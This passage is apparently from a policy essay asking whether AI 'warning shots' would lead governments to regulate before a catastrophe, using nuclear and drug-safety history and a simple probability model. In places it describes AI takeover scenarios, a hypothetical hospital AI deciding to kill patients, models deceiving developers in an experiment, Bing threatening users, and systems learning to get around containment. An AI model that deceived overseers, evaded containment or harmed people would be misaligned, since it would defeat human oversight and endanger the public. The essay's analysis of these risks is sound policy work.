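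Trial and error works only when each error is small enough for society to survive, and when people can notice it, trace its cause and correct it before a much larger one happens. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths met these conditions, because doctors traced them to one product and Congress changed the law before anything worse happened. CFCs met them less well, because the gases already in the air would stay there for decades whatever governments decided.

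The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, became public within days and came from agents that OpenAI could switch off. Other AI errors may be harder to correct. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall downloaded copies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt frontier AI development, doubt that AI companies can find the causes of their errors. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these companies with NASA. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and built a safer spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong.

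This is a real difference, but regulators can sometimes find a remedy without establishing the cause, as they did with trading halts after the Flash Crash. Better containment of AI systems during tests could work similarly, provided the systems cannot learn to get around it.

### Harm that leaves no second chance

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Survivors of a disaster can investigate it and change what they do, but an extinction leaves no survivors. Bostrom lists Chernobyl and Bhopal among the disasters that have shaped how people cope with danger. Humanity as a whole recovered easily from both, so he thinks the habits and institutions they produced are a poor guide to a danger that people must prevent the first time.

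Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, says that if an AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump* (2026) quotes this remark and his comment that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

Bostrom's reasoning is hard to fault if the catastrophe would end humanity, but it does not show that AI could cause such a catastrophe or how likely one is. Hinton's comparison is persuasive only to people who already accept a probability close to his 10 percent. A government that blocked every technology that could conceivably cause a disaster would have stopped gene-splicing, although the epidemic that critics of the technique feared never happened.

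Acting early is also difficult, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, owners of finished reactors had to protect cables that were already installed.

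Collingridge's answer to this dilemma was to prefer technologies and policies that people could easily reverse if they turned out badly. He did not expect better forecasts to solve it. The gene-splicing guidelines fit his advice once the NIH had added a procedure for revising them. For AI, his advice would favour requiring people to keep the ability to shut systems down over prescribing how to build them.

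The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI is improving faster than evidence about its risks is arriving. A government that acts on little evidence may impose rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

Some rules can ease this dilemma by producing evidence, as the Seveso directive's accident register did for chemical plants. California's incident reports could do the same for AI without restricting what companies build, but only if the law's definition of an incident covers the events that matter.

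### Three Mile Island and a Chernobyl to come

In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that the summer's attack on Hugging Face was similar to the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He meant an AI-driven attack that causes a huge power failure or shuts down the financial system for a week. He thought the world could recover from such an attack and that its leaders might then pay attention.

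TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* applies the Three Mile Island comparison to the future attack instead. Mediafax's version makes more sense, because Hinton was predicting that a Chernobyl would follow a milder accident that had already happened.

The history of nuclear power only partly supports the hope that a mild accident will prevent a severe one. Three Mile Island led to American reforms within two years, but those reforms did not reach the Soviet Union, where the Chernobyl accident happened seven years after Three Mile Island. If AI follows the same course, American companies may learn from the Hugging Face breach, but a worse accident may still come from a developer in another country or from someone using a model that anyone can download.

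Hinton wants governments to act before a disaster. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he calls for a body like the FDA, to which companies would have to show that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He thinks thalidomide proved that selling a product first and suing its maker afterwards is the wrong approach. The FDA could hold thalidomide back because of a law that followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. His example therefore supports prior approval, but it also shows that a government can learn from a disaster if the disaster is small enough.

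### How a warning can fail

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment, decides that its patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

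Elmore concludes that a warning works only if people already know what evidence would show that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it appears and know what to do next. Her scenario may overstate the confusion, because investigators would probably check early whether the hospitals used the same software. But she also gives a real example, recalling that AI safety researchers had agreed they would want to stop development if a model deceived its developers about its aims. When an Anthropic experiment produced this kind of behaviour, they argued about whether it counted.

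A reader replying to Elmore quoted a related objection from the writer Gwern, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does little harm, so anyone who doubted the danger can take it as proof that the danger is small. Gwern was writing about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. People mostly found the threats funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near-misses suggest that this reaction is common.

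*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, lists eight conditions for a warning that would lead governments to restrain the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. The event has to be likely, and early enough to leave time for a response. It has to be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it, and it has to turn them against further development instead of making them want more. Somebody also has to have a suitable policy ready. The table gives the essay's main doubts about four possible warnings.

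| Possible warning | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic caused with AI's help | Sudden and deadly | AI's role would be hard to prove, and people would want AI to help find treatments |
| An AI-driven attack on power or water supplies | Disrupts daily life | People may get used to such attacks, and companies would offer AI as the defence |
| Armed robots controlling a crowd | Frightening pictures | People might blame the police or the robots' makers |
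| AI directing military operations | Shows commanders how powerful AI is | Mostly secret, and likely to make armies want more AI |

Few events could meet all eight conditions, but weaker laws can pass with much less. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws without any such event.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares took COVID-19 as evidence that governments respond badly even to an obvious warning. He and Yudkowsky add in their 2025 essay that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt to take over. Any disaster people survived would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

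A shock can make a government speed up technological development. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed a large education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, according to the online essay *Warning shots*. If Americans blamed an AI disaster on China, they might respond the same way.

### Reasons to expect a stronger response

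*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay from an online forum, argues that COVID-19 is a poor comparison for an AI disaster. Most people see a pandemic as a natural event with no obvious culprit to punish, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it, which politicians would compete to condemn. The essay's main example is Three Mile Island, which it says led to rules so strict that new American reactors became uneconomical.

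The example is weak, because orders for new reactors had almost stopped before the accident. The point about blame is more convincing, because anger at General Motors for harassing Ralph Nader helped pass the 1966 car-safety law.

One reader of the essay expected a large AI disaster to bring strong rules but thought smaller disasters, which are more likely, might not. Others thought research would move abroad or into secret projects, and that Congress might accidentally ban useful safety research.

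Some campaigners think governments could act before any disaster, because an AI catastrophe would threaten politicians as well as everyone else. In the past, legislators could usually wait for a disaster without much danger to themselves. Nuclear weapons were an exception, because a nuclear war would have endangered politicians too. After the Second World War, the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms, and each built thousands of weapons.

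Personal danger to politicians has had mixed effects in other cases too. After Senator Cutting died in a plane crash, his colleagues took three years to pass an aviation law. In 2020 COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital, but the pandemic led to little lasting reform. Leaders also have to believe the danger is real, and Trump has called it a hoax.

There are also reasons to expect a warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI looks less likely to go quickly from seeming harmless to being unstoppable than early writers on AI safety often assumed. AI has turned out to be good at some tasks and poor at others, and it may improve gradually. A flawed system might therefore try something dangerous before it was capable of succeeding. If each of 50 systems had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 92 percent (1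 − 0.95⁵⁰). This assumes that the systems behave independently, but copies of the same model might all hold back for the same reason.

People who disagree about whether warnings will work often agree that somebody should prepare for them. A student's column in The Progressive in April 2026 called for a law letting the government immediately shut down a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide much of that power. But preparation does not guarantee a good response. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them.

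### The case against early rules

Lind (2026) argues in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and would regulate those uses instead of the technology. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and has pointed out that AI companies have no exemption from laws against dangerous products. But Khan also wrote that governments "can and must" pursue new measures alongside the old ones, so her view only partly supports his argument.

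Regulating each use of AI separately makes sense for a medical chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. It works less well for a general-purpose model, whose faults can affect every industry that uses it. Oversight of ammonium nitrate was similarly split among several authorities in Beirut and in West, Texas, and none of them covered the whole danger. Lawsuits and prosecutions also come after the harm, and the threat of punishment did little to make steamboats safer under the act of 1838.

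The law firm Morrison Foerster takes a view close to Wildavsky's. It sees AI as another technology that has outpaced its regulators, and expects safety rules to develop gradually through experience and enforcement. Rules for chatbots and faked nude pictures are already developing this way. People who want to wait have to believe that AI's serious harms will leave time for correction, even if they don't think AI is harmless.

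### An illustrative model

A simple model can show which of these disagreements matter most. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose warnings arrive at random, averaging w a year, and catastrophes do too, averaging c a year. The government starts work on a law after the first warning. The law takes effect L years later and prevents any further catastrophe.

For the law to come first, a warning has to arrive before any catastrophe, which has a probability of w/(w + c). Then no catastrophe may happen during the L years of work, which has a probability of e^(−cL). Multiplying the two gives

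chance that the law comes first = w/(w + c) × e^(−cL)

If warnings come every two years on average (w = 0.5), catastrophes come every twenty (c = 0.05) and a law takes five years (L = 5), the chance is 0.909 × 0.779, or about 71 percent. The table shows how the result changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that an effective law comes first |
|---|---|
| As above | 71% |
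| The law takes 1 year | 86% |
| The law takes 7½ years, like the first Seveso directive | 62% |
| Only one warning in five leads to a law | 52% |
| Half of laws fail, and the government tries again after the next warning | 55% |
| There is a 30% chance that catastrophes have no smaller versions | 50% |
| Catastrophes come four times as often (c = 0.2) | 26% |

If only one warning in five leads to a law and half of those laws fail, the chance drops to 35 percent. A shorter lag matters more when catastrophe is more likely. At the higher catastrophe rate, cutting the lag from five years to one raises the chance from 26 to 58 percent.

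The model is probably too optimistic in some ways. It assumes that one government's law can prevent catastrophes everywhere. It also keeps c constant, but the danger may grow as AI becomes more capable, and a law begun after a late warning would then have less time to work. On the other hand, companies may become more careful after a warning without waiting for a law, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

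If the government starts work on a law immediately, without waiting for a warning, the chance becomes p × e^(−cL), where p is the probability that the early law works. With a five-year lag, a law that is certain to work gives a 78 percent chance, only slightly better than the 71 percent from waiting. An early law therefore needs at least a 91 percent chance of working to match one that follows a warning and is certain to work. This threshold falls to 69 percent if the government can try again after a later warning. If only one warning in five leads to a law, the two thresholds are 67 and 31 percent.

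Wildavsky's approach therefore does well in the model when warnings are frequent and governments act on them. Early rules do better when people ignore most warnings. Waiting for a warning achieves nothing if catastrophes have no smaller versions that could serve as one.

An early rule can be worthwhile even if it removes only part of the danger. If a modest rule halved the rate of catastrophes while the government waited for a warning, the chance that a full law would come in time would rise from 71 to 84 percent, almost as much as it would from cutting the lag from five years to one.
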